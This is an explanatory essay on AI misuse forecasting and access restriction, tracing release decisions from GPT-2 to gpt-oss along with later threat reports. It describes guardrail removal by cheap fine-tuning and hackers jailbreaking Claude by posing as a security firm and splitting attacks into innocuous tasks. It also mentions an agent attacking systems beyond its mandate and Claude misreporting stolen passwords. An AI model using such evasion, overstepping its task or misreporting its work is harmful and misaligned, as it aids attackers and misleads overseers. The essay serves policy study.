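# Can AI developers foresee misuse and restrict access before a capability spreads?

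## What would it take to stay ahead of misuse?

Misuse of artificial intelligence means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as by writing fraudulent emails or breaking into a hospital's computers. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, are the first to learn what those systems can do. Some of them argue that this lets them stay ahead of misuse by predicting how people will abuse a new capability, limiting who gets it and giving everyone else time to prepare. Critics answer that abuse is hard to predict, that access spreads despite restrictions and that a competitor soon releases a model with the same capability.

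Before releasing a model, a developer may discover that it can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. This ability is dual-use because a software company can use it to fix its own products and a criminal gang can use it to break into them. The developer could let anyone download the model, sell access to every customer, admit only vetted security teams, or keep the model to itself. Anthropic, a US developer, faced this decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld the model from general release and gave selected firms and software maintainers access for defensive work, because it expected the capability to spread soon, possibly to actors less committed to safety.

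Writers on AI release define misuse differently. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, discusses malicious use and unintentional misuse together, and Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, wants access controls to prevent harm whether or not the user intended it. For deciding who may use a model, a narrower definition that covers only intentional harm is more useful, because that harm depends on who the user is. This definition excludes accidents, such as a clinic following a model's wrong advice about a dose, or an engineer retraining a model for a harmless purpose and unknowingly weakening its safety training, a risk that Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe in *Beyond the Binary*. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking into one company's servers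 when its user told it to test another's. Vetting keeps out criminals but does little to prevent this kind of harm, because the agent's user may be a trustworthy security engineer whom a vetting programme would admit.

### Three conditions

A restriction can protect people from misuse only if the developer recognises the danger in time and can limit who uses the model, and if rivals do not release the same capability before protection is in place.

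The developer of the flaw-finding model has to recognize that the model adds enough to what attackers can already do with existing tools (its marginal risk) to justify holding it back. It doesn't need to know which hospital a gang will attack. A more selective restriction requires more foresight. Keeping the whole model in house takes little more than a well-founded suspicion, while releasing it with a filter that stops people writing attacks but lets them repair code takes a fairly exact idea of what an attack will look like. If the developer doesn't foresee the misuse, it releases the model without restrictions, like any other product. It can also withhold a harmless model by mistake, in which case defenders lose a useful tool with no gain in safety.

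To control access, a developer has to stop thieves from copying the model from its servers, customers from sharing passwords, and users from getting the model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. If these controls fail, attackers get access even though the developer knows about the danger. The restriction may then stop only the users who obey the rules.

The condition about time concerns other companies. The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in one developer's restricted model and a comparable one becoming available for anyone to download. The head start is the part of the lag when defenders can use the capability and attackers cannot. If rivals release early, even perfect foresight and control protect people only briefly, because attackers turn to the rival's model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a critique of restrictions on single models, grants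 that they gain time but argues that it may be very little. On 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation in which a second developer's model scored 71.4 percent on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos. A matching score does not by itself give attackers access, since the second developer can restrict its model too. But even an uninterrupted head start does no good by itself, because a software fix protects only the users who install it, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out.

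Restriction works only if all three conditions hold, so its chance of success is no higher than that of the least likely condition and usually somewhat lower. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). In practice, the conditions depend on one another. A developer with two years before rivals catch up can misjudge a danger at first and still correct the mistake if it has kept control of the model, which depends mostly on what it handed over at release.

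### Model weights and the range of release options

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, at great expense, and that determine how the model responds to users. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own or its partners' services, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues explain that "open source" properly also includes the training data and code, which developers of supposedly open models often leave out. The weights matter most for misuse because someone who has them can repurpose the model without rebuilding it from scratch.

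Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and releasing it as a public file. Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, arranged releases from 2018 to 2022 along a gradient of six levels. The examples below show how developers first released each system, though some systems later became more open.

| Level of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
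|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a description and selected samples | Everything | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over weeks or months | Delay, change or cancel the next stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Monitor, filter, suspend users | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API (a connection for other software) | Requests from their own programs, sometimes limited retraining | Monitor, filter, cap the volume of use, suspend users | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
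| Downloadable | The weights | Little beyond enforcing a licence | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Little beyond enforcing a licence | BigScience's BLOOM |

The central trade-off in Solaiman's scheme is that each step towards openness lets outsiders audit and study the system more thoroughly but leaves the developer less able to control risk. A preference for caution therefore does not settle how much access to give, because restricting access may exclude the researchers who would have noticed the danger.

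Developers can also gate access, admitting only approved people. A trusted access programme, for example, gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Gating works better when a company hosts its model than when it shares the weights, because the host can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. A researcher who has received the weights can send them to other people. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but according to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

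The gradient describes only access. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that the usual debate over open and closed models conflates the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain it. The developer of the flaw-finding model has already made the first decision by training it, perhaps without noticing.

### Structured access, and why weights cannot come back

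Shevlane called the middle of this range structured access. The developer sets up a controlled interaction between user and model, using two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the model, like trained refusals, or applied around it, like checks on customers' identities. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the model or building another version without the limits. A developer that wanted to offer access to its flaw-finding model might admit only people who maintain important software, allow them to examine only their own code, and keep the weights on its servers. The first two limits depend on the third, because a user who can retrain the model can remove its refusals.

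Structured access rests on the idea that software is both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to recreate it. Withholding only selected pieces of information is a poor substitute. When Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, they published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Some users could then do nothing with it, while others found replacement code online. Shevlane argues that no level of knowledge about a dual-use technology lets a user achieve only the good ends. Developers therefore need another way to control use, and a hosted service can provide one. With GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it forbade and those it reviewed case by case, and it could change the rules as it learned more.

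Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies the publication of weights as the critical boundary. Before that point, the developer can update its filters, watch how people use the model, cut off an account or shut the system down. Afterwards, it can do none of this to copies running on other people's machines, and anyone who has a copy can make more. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The published weights retain their safety training, but a new holder can remove it cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce when the developer cannot see how people use the model.

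A developer can only partly reverse hosted access. Closing an account stops future requests, but an attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw still knows about it, and someone who has collected enough of the model's answers can use them to train an imitation. Still, a developer that withholds weights can publish them later, whereas publishing them is irreversible. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore treats withholding as a decision that needs review. It lists events that should reopen the question, including the appearance of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed a model's guardrails, and a failure to deploy promised protections.

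### Collingridge's dilemma

Being able to reverse a decision matters most when you know little about its consequences, and developers have seen little of what people will do with a model when they choose how to release it. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his argument that avoiding a technology's harms requires that people know about them and can still change the technology. These requirements closely resemble foresight and control; AI developers also face the condition about time because each is one firm among several. Collingridge argued that the two requirements are seldom met at the same time. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify a change. By the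 time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive.

His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone knew about the harm, but whole cities depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economies, so inattention does not fully explain the early ignorance. Open weights make the late stage of the dilemma harsher than it was for cars, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A government can still recall a car or ban leaded petrol, although doing so is expensive.

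Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them easily. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling stress his related advice to keep several technical options open and avoid depending on any one. Hosted access fits this advice well, unlike publishing model weights.

But correctability costs money, and Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the harm. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for a system to monitor air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution. The developer of the flaw finder has a milder version of this problem, because it must choose how strictly to vet its users, and for how long, without knowing how many attacks it is preventing. Croy's own answer is that we can foresee some consequences of most technologies,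 though less clearly than in hindsight. The consequences of an electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. The flaw finder looks more like the electric car, since criminals have attacked software for decades and the developer knows what kind of harm to expect, if not how much. If an ability had no such history, its harms would be harder to forecast, as the car's were in 1908.

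### Learning from small releases

Staged release is an attempt to learn something about misuse early, while access is still easy to restrict. The developer releases a weaker version, or gives access to a small group, and uses what it observes to decide on the next step. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI published GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes over nine months so that findings from the smaller models would inform what it did with the larger ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) also describes the delay as an effort to gain time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt.

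The term has since become looser for closed models, and usually means that a few customers get access before the rest. Developers still sometimes follow the older idea of learning from a less dangerous model first. When Anthropic announced its restrictions in April 2026, it planned to try out new safeguards on a less risky model before offering models of Mythos's class more widely.

The method depends on the smaller model resembling the larger one. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest model, months of watching a smaller one may give no warning of it. Shevlane notes that size is also a crude control, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including legitimate uses. He classes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure of information, with no control over modification, and so outside structured access. If a company gives early access only to people it already has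 ties to, it will see only how they use the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral third party choose the early users, to reveal a wider range of uses.

Staged release also takes time, and the developer does not control how much time is available. OpenAI had shown others what to build by describing GPT-2 and publishing its smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could replicate the results even if OpenAI never released the full model.

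## What happened when developers held systems back between 2019 and 2025?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and took almost nine months to release all of it. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more, although it sometimes wandered off the subject or described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the abuses the company expected: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam, and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information such as passwords). OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code.

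The company expected the restriction to limit how many organisations could initially reproduce the work, and to give the field time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

OpenAI planned the release in stages only after publishing the first version of GPT-2 in February 2019. In May it adopted the term "staged release" and published a second version. The versions grew from 124 million parameters, or weights, in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's reasons changed as other groups caught up. In May it argued that many actors could already train something like the 355-million version. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly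 to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

### What outside researchers learned from GPT-2

OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, under a non-commercial contract, through a secure interface, or both. The universities of Oregon and Texas studied bias and the detection of machine-written text. Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies worked more directly on misuse.

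Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe fake news written by GPT-2. In their early experiments, a person picked the best articles. In one group, 72 percent of readers found these credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A propagandist working at scale would have no time to choose articles, so the follow-up study used stories that nobody had selected by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of a Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

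The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. Many readers excused the errors they noticed because the story as a whole seemed plausible, but one objected that an article described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

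OpenAI cited the small difference between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model. This was a sound estimate of marginal risk in November 2019, but it compared the full model with one that OpenAI had itself released three months before. If a developer always compares its next version with its last one, a series of small steps can add up to a large one. The score rose by 0.84 points from the 355-million-parameter version to the full model, more than four times the increase that OpenAI cited.

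Credibility is also only part of what makes propaganda harmful. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported that readers mostly couldn't tell the model's text from human writing, but that reading it hardly changed their views on policy.

The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each small collection, which means they trained it further on those texts. The resulting models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and a program that sorted texts by topic could mostly tell the ideologies apart. The models made some mistakes, such as a passage attacking Christianity from the white supremacist model, apparently because its source material included a manifesto that set out such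 arguments in order to rebut them. The study established that extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but it could not show whether any of them wanted to.

Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. When the researchers tested an existing detector, built by the makers of a similar model called GROVER, it missed most of the extremist text. It almost never flagged human writing, though, so they suggested that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from one account would justify suspicion. OpenAI built its own detector, which caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. In August the company had estimated that a working system would need 99.9 percent or better, so the delay did not produce a usable defence. The delay did produce a public set of sample outputs, about 250,000 for each version and setting, which let outsiders work on detection without the weights.

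### How students copied GPT-2

While the partners were at work, others were rebuilding the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made a replica and announced that he would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, a note on his model, he conceded that releasing it would have had less impact than releasing the original, but he thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

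Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just taken master's degrees at Brown University, published their copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced the original. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues built it with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the published code for GROVER and reused a component that OpenAI had released with its small versions of GPT-2. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as OpenAI had done. Training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The finished model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard tests they tried.

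They copied GPT-2 partly to show that if two beginners could do it, many others could too. They argued that publishing the copy would at least help people building defences. Their dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it became the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone. Gokaslan attributed its success to OpenAI's refusal to release the original.

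### Whether the GPT-2 delay did any good

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) found academic researchers largely hostile within a day of the GPT-2 announcement. Many thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

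In August 2019, Cohen claimed in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly contradict him. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a Facebook model of a different design, which outperformed a GPT-2 of the same size at detection. But Facebook had trained RoBERTa partly on OpenWebText, so OpenAI's detector benefited from the students' copy of the training data that OpenAI had withheld.

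Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that a staged release achieved little for a model as easy to copy as GPT-2, but that it might set a useful precedent. There is some evidence that it did. GROVER's developers released their model in stages, Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. The precedent had limits, because a staged release works best when developers know each other's plans. Solaiman and colleagues reported that before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and that afterwards it could rarely find out how much progress others had made in replicating the model.

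OpenAI later played down the danger. In 2025 it described GPT-2 as a case of outsized caution, which it attributed to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported the reply of Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release. Brundage denied that the belief had played any part and objected to the suggestion that a developer needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back. OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports him on the motive, since it lists ordinary fears such as spam and fake news. Brundage also recalled that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. It did so from May 2019 onwards, but this was not yet the plan in February.

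### GPT-3 and its open counterparts

OpenAI stopped publishing weights with its next model, GPT-3. Announced in May 2020, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and from June customers could use it only through an API. OpenAI feared much the same abuses as before, which GPT-3's better writing would make easier. It also wanted to sell access, and few outsiders had computers that could run a model that large, so the restriction would have made commercial sense even without concerns about misuse.

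Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, was among the first to try to build an open version of GPT-3. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he recalls that the research group EleutherAI began as something of a joke among friends who thought it would be fun to make their own GPT-3. In 2021 the group published GPT-Neo and GPT-J, along with the training data. GPT-J, the larger model, had 6 billion parameters, about as many as one of the cheaper GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold. OpenAI had kept the sizes of the models behind its API secret, but Solaiman notes that outsiders used EleutherAI's testing software to work them out from the models' answers alone.

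A model of GPT-3's full size took longer to become available. In May 2022 Meta offered one, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied for it. Two months later, and 25 months after the GPT-3 API opened, the BigScience project put BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, online for anyone to download. Models of the same size can differ in quality, so matching GPT-3's quality may have taken longer.

GPT-3 therefore stayed ahead of open models about four times as long as GPT-2 had. Keeping the weights behind an API helped, but the main obstacle to replicating the model was probably money. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 in the millions of dollars, far more than two students with a grant of computing time could afford. OpenAI chose to end the waiting list in November 2021, before anyone had published a model of the same size, and it kept the weights private.

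### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI's lead in generating images was much shorter. In April 2022 it announced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. The company worried about fake pictures of real people, sexual and violent images, and images that reinforce stereotypes. It removed much of the explicit material from the training data and blocked requests for forbidden content.

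On 22 August 2022, four and a half months later, the British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The model ran on a good home computer. It came with a filter for sexual images and a licence that prohibited harmful uses, but users could switch off the filter by changing a few lines of code. The weights had leaked early, but this made little difference because Stability AI already planned to release them.

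OpenAI dropped its waiting list at the end of September, crediting what it had learned about misuse and improvements to its filters. Pressure from a free competitor may also have contributed. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had been admitting growing numbers of users since the spring.

The two companies had made opposite judgements about the same capability, and the more permissive judgement determined what the public could do with it. After August, DALL-E 2's rules still applied to OpenAI's service, but anyone willing to install the alternative could avoid them.

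### LLaMA leaks

Meta tried to share weights only with researchers. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, and invited academics, civil society groups, government bodies and industry laboratories to apply for copies. Meta said it was restricting the models to research to prevent misuse. They were unusually good for their size, and in Meta's own tests the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

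A week later somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect, and within days programmers had the smallest version running on a laptop. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to use, including most businesses.

OpenAI had also shared unreleased models with outsiders in 2019, and no leak followed, but it had only four partners and negotiated at length with each. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that every additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely. If each recipient had a one in a thousand chance of letting the weights out, the chance of a leak would be about 0.4 percent with four recipients and 63 percent with a thousand (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Vetting can lower the risk from each person, but a programme meant to serve a whole research community has to admit many people,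 and any one of them could leak the weights, carelessly or on purpose.

### Voice Engine arrives in a crowded market

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a system that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It had developed the system in late 2022 and let a small group of partners try it for purposes such as helping patients who had lost their speech. The partners had to get consent from the people whose voices they copied and tell listeners that the voices were artificial. OpenAI feared impersonation, particularly in a year with many elections, and would not say whether or when it would release the system widely. A year later, the system was still not widely available.

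In March 2024, anyone who wanted to clone a voice could do it without OpenAI. The start-up ElevenLabs had sold the service since early 2023, and Coqui and MyShell had each put a voice-cloning model online for download. OpenAI might have had the best system, but a fraudster doesn't need that to impersonate a pensioner's grandson over the phone.

OpenAI therefore could not delay voice cloning in general. It may still have kept some people from trying it, since ChatGPT had a much larger audience than any of the specialists and would have exposed people to the tool who had never looked for one. Nobody has measured how many of them would have abused it. OpenAI also used the announcement to urge banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That was good advice in 2024, but OpenAI could have given the same advice while releasing the product.

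Microsoft's VALL-E 2 needed as little as three seconds of audio to imitate a voice. Clark reports in *Import AI 377* that the company claimed to have matched human speech for the first time and did not release the system either.

### A short delay for gpt-oss

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to publish weights again, and it planned to release an open-weight language model in mid-July. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests and pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were published. OpenAI released the model in two sizes, as gpt-oss, on 5 August.

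The main fear about gpt-oss was that someone would retrain it to help make biological weapons or break into computers. OpenAI's researchers tried to do this themselves before release, to judge how the model would behave if misused. According to Zhang, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of the practical knowledge that biological work requires, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities already available.

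These results gave OpenAI little reason to withhold the model, because two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed about as well on the same test and were already online when the tests ended. An attacker could have downloaded something similar whatever OpenAI decided, so the 25 days did not protect the public from the capability. They did give OpenAI information while it could still call off the release, and less than a month was a short wait for that benefit.

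### Which delays bought time

Restrictions ended in three ways in these cases. Someone outside the company built an equivalent (GPT-2 and DALL-E 2), someone with access passed the model on (LLaMA), or the developer chose to release a model openly (gpt-oss). These endings can overlap. OpenAI chose to publish the full GPT-2 three months after the students' equivalent had removed most of the reason to withhold it.

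Restricting GPT-3 delayed the spread of its capability the longest, by two years. The delay was roughly half a year or less for GPT-2 and DALL-E 2, and a week for LLaMA. The restrictions on Voice Engine and gpt-oss caused no delay, in the sense that comparable tools were available before the restriction began or while it lasted. How strictly a developer guarded its model explains little of the difference. OpenAI let far more people use GPT-3 than Voice Engine, yet GPT-3's capability took longer to spread because, for most of that time, nobody else who could afford to build an equivalent was willing to give it away.

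OpenAI saw no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2 during the staged release. This is consistent with the delay having prevented harm, but equally consistent with the model being of little use to criminals, or with misuse that OpenAI could not see. Its staff watched public forums, where they found talk about spam and phishing but no working code. They acknowledged that criminal groups and governments would be much harder to observe.

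From August 2019, anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and readers in the Cornell study found its articles almost as credible as the full model's. If many amateur propagandists had wanted a tool of this quality, some of them should have appeared on the forums before the full model's release in November. None did, so withholding the full model for those last three months probably prevented little amateur misuse. This reasoning doesn't extend to GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released, or to Voice Engine.

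| System | What the developer feared | What it restricted | Time until something comparable was freely available | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, impersonation, online abuse, spam and phishing | Weights of the larger versions, training data and code | About 6 months | OpenAI's own decision, after independent replication |
| GPT-3 (2020) | The same abuses, at lower cost | Weights; access through an API with a waiting list | About 25 months for a model of equal size | OpenAI's own decision for the waiting list; weights stayed closed |
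| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Fake pictures of real people, sexual and violent images, stereotypes | Weights; access from a waiting list, with filters | About 4½ months | A rival's open release, then OpenAI's own decision to drop the waiting list |
| LLaMA (2023) | Misuse in general | Weights, for approved researchers only | 1 week | Leak |
| Voice Engine (2024) | Impersonation, especially around elections | The whole system, except for a few partners | None: rivals already offered voice cloning | Still in force a year after the announcement |
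| gpt-oss (2025) | Retraining for biological weapons or cyberattacks | Everything, for 25 days of further tests | None: similar open-weight models were already online | OpenAI's own decision |

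## How well have developers predicted the misuse that followed?

Each of these restrictions depended on a forecast of abuse, and enough time has passed to compare some of those forecasts with what people did. A year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might exploit AI that already existed or could plausibly exist within five years. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic.

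"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argued mainly that AI would reduce the labour needed for attacks. Without AI, a phisher has to choose between sending crude messages to millions of people and researching a few victims well enough to fool them. If AI did the research and the writing, a gang could send tailored messages in bulk, even in a language that none of its members spoke. The paper predicted similar changes in hacking and propaganda. It also described hypothetical scenarios, including ransomware that is continually updated to exploit newly discovered software flaws, and a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister.

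"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) cautioned that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that people would invent uses nobody had foreseen. The caution was sensible, but it makes the paper's predictions hard to score. Its list of dangers runs from election propaganda to swarms of drones, so it will contain much of what later happens without telling a developer which danger to guard against first.

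OpenAI's list of fears for GPT-2, from fake news to phishing, was shorter, but its staff later studied propaganda more closely with researchers at Georgetown and Stanford. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. It predicted that language models would attract more propagandists, help firms that sell propaganda, and make campaigns larger and cheaper. Chatbots might argue with people one at a time. Messages might become more persuasive, and also harder to trace because propagandists would no longer need to paste the same text everywhere. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find the models useful, but unsure exactly how.

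Some of their evidence came from researchers who had tried the method. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. In another experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the rest, and on some topics the legislators answered both kinds equally often. These experiments showed that the method could work, but not that propagandists would prefer it to hired writers.

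### What people did with GPT-3

By the time that study appeared, OpenAI had watched its own customers for more than two years. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared for misleading political content and for malicious software from Codex, its code-writing model. It also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, abuse that it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common.

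OpenAI had listed spam among its concerns in 2019, so the medical advertisements were surprising only in their number. Racist role-play was surprising for a different reason, because it doesn't have to deceive anyone and a company mainly worried about the public being misled could easily overlook it.

OpenAI also misjudged the form propaganda would take. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

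OpenAI published no figures with this account, and the abuse it caught was probably not a representative sample. A racist fantasy is easy to recognise, but a propagandist may look like an ordinary marketing firm, and Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that marketing firms would probably get access because they have legitimate uses for the model. Still, OpenAI had designed its detection to look for the abuses it expected and found others, so it does seem to have been surprised.

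### What the threat reports count

Developers have since published more about the abuse they find. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed in February 2024 that state-backed groups had been using OpenAI's models. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its rules, and it wrote that most were adding AI to old methods to work faster. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini chatbot, and that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operations. Google also found gains in productivity but no new kinds of attack. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some over $500,000.

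These reports support the general 2018 forecast that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper. They can't show how common misuse is, because the companies count different things (networks, countries, victims) and don't give misuse as a share of all use. A company may also report more cases because it has hired more investigators.

Each developer also sees only the misuse on its own services. In 2025 Ukrainian officials discovered malicious software that used a language model to write its commands while it ran, and Google later attributed the software to Russian military hackers. It accessed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not have found it by monitoring their own customers.

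### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

The closest match to the 2018 hacking forecast is a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, by a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but China denied this. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

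The hackers chose the targets and connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools. They told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the victims' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People intervened at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

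Brundage and colleagues foresaw software that would hack alone or with people and relieve attackers' shortage of skilled labour. They were less accurate about how a government might obtain it. They worried that well-resourced attackers would steal AI code through espionage, but GTG-1002 used a commercial service. Anthropic was therefore able to notice the campaign and close the accounts, though only after the hackers had broken into some of the victims' systems.

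### Sexual images of real people

AI-made sexual images of real people are a better test of foresight than espionage, because developers could see this harm before they released the tools that made it common. In late 2017, as Brundage and his co-authors were finishing their report, Reddit users began sharing pornographic videos into which they had edited other people's faces. The report mentioned these "deepfakes" as an early sign that people would stop believing video evidence. But it also noted that the videos were clearly labelled as fiction, and a woman whose face appears in such a video suffers even if every viewer knows that it is fake.

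In 2019 the monitoring company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and classed 96 percent as non-consensual pornography. Anyone releasing an image generator in 2022 could therefore have known that some people would use it to make sexual images of others without their consent. OpenAI's precautions with DALL-E 2 appear to have worked fairly well. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular individuals on a large scale, although researchers did get some explicit images past its filters.

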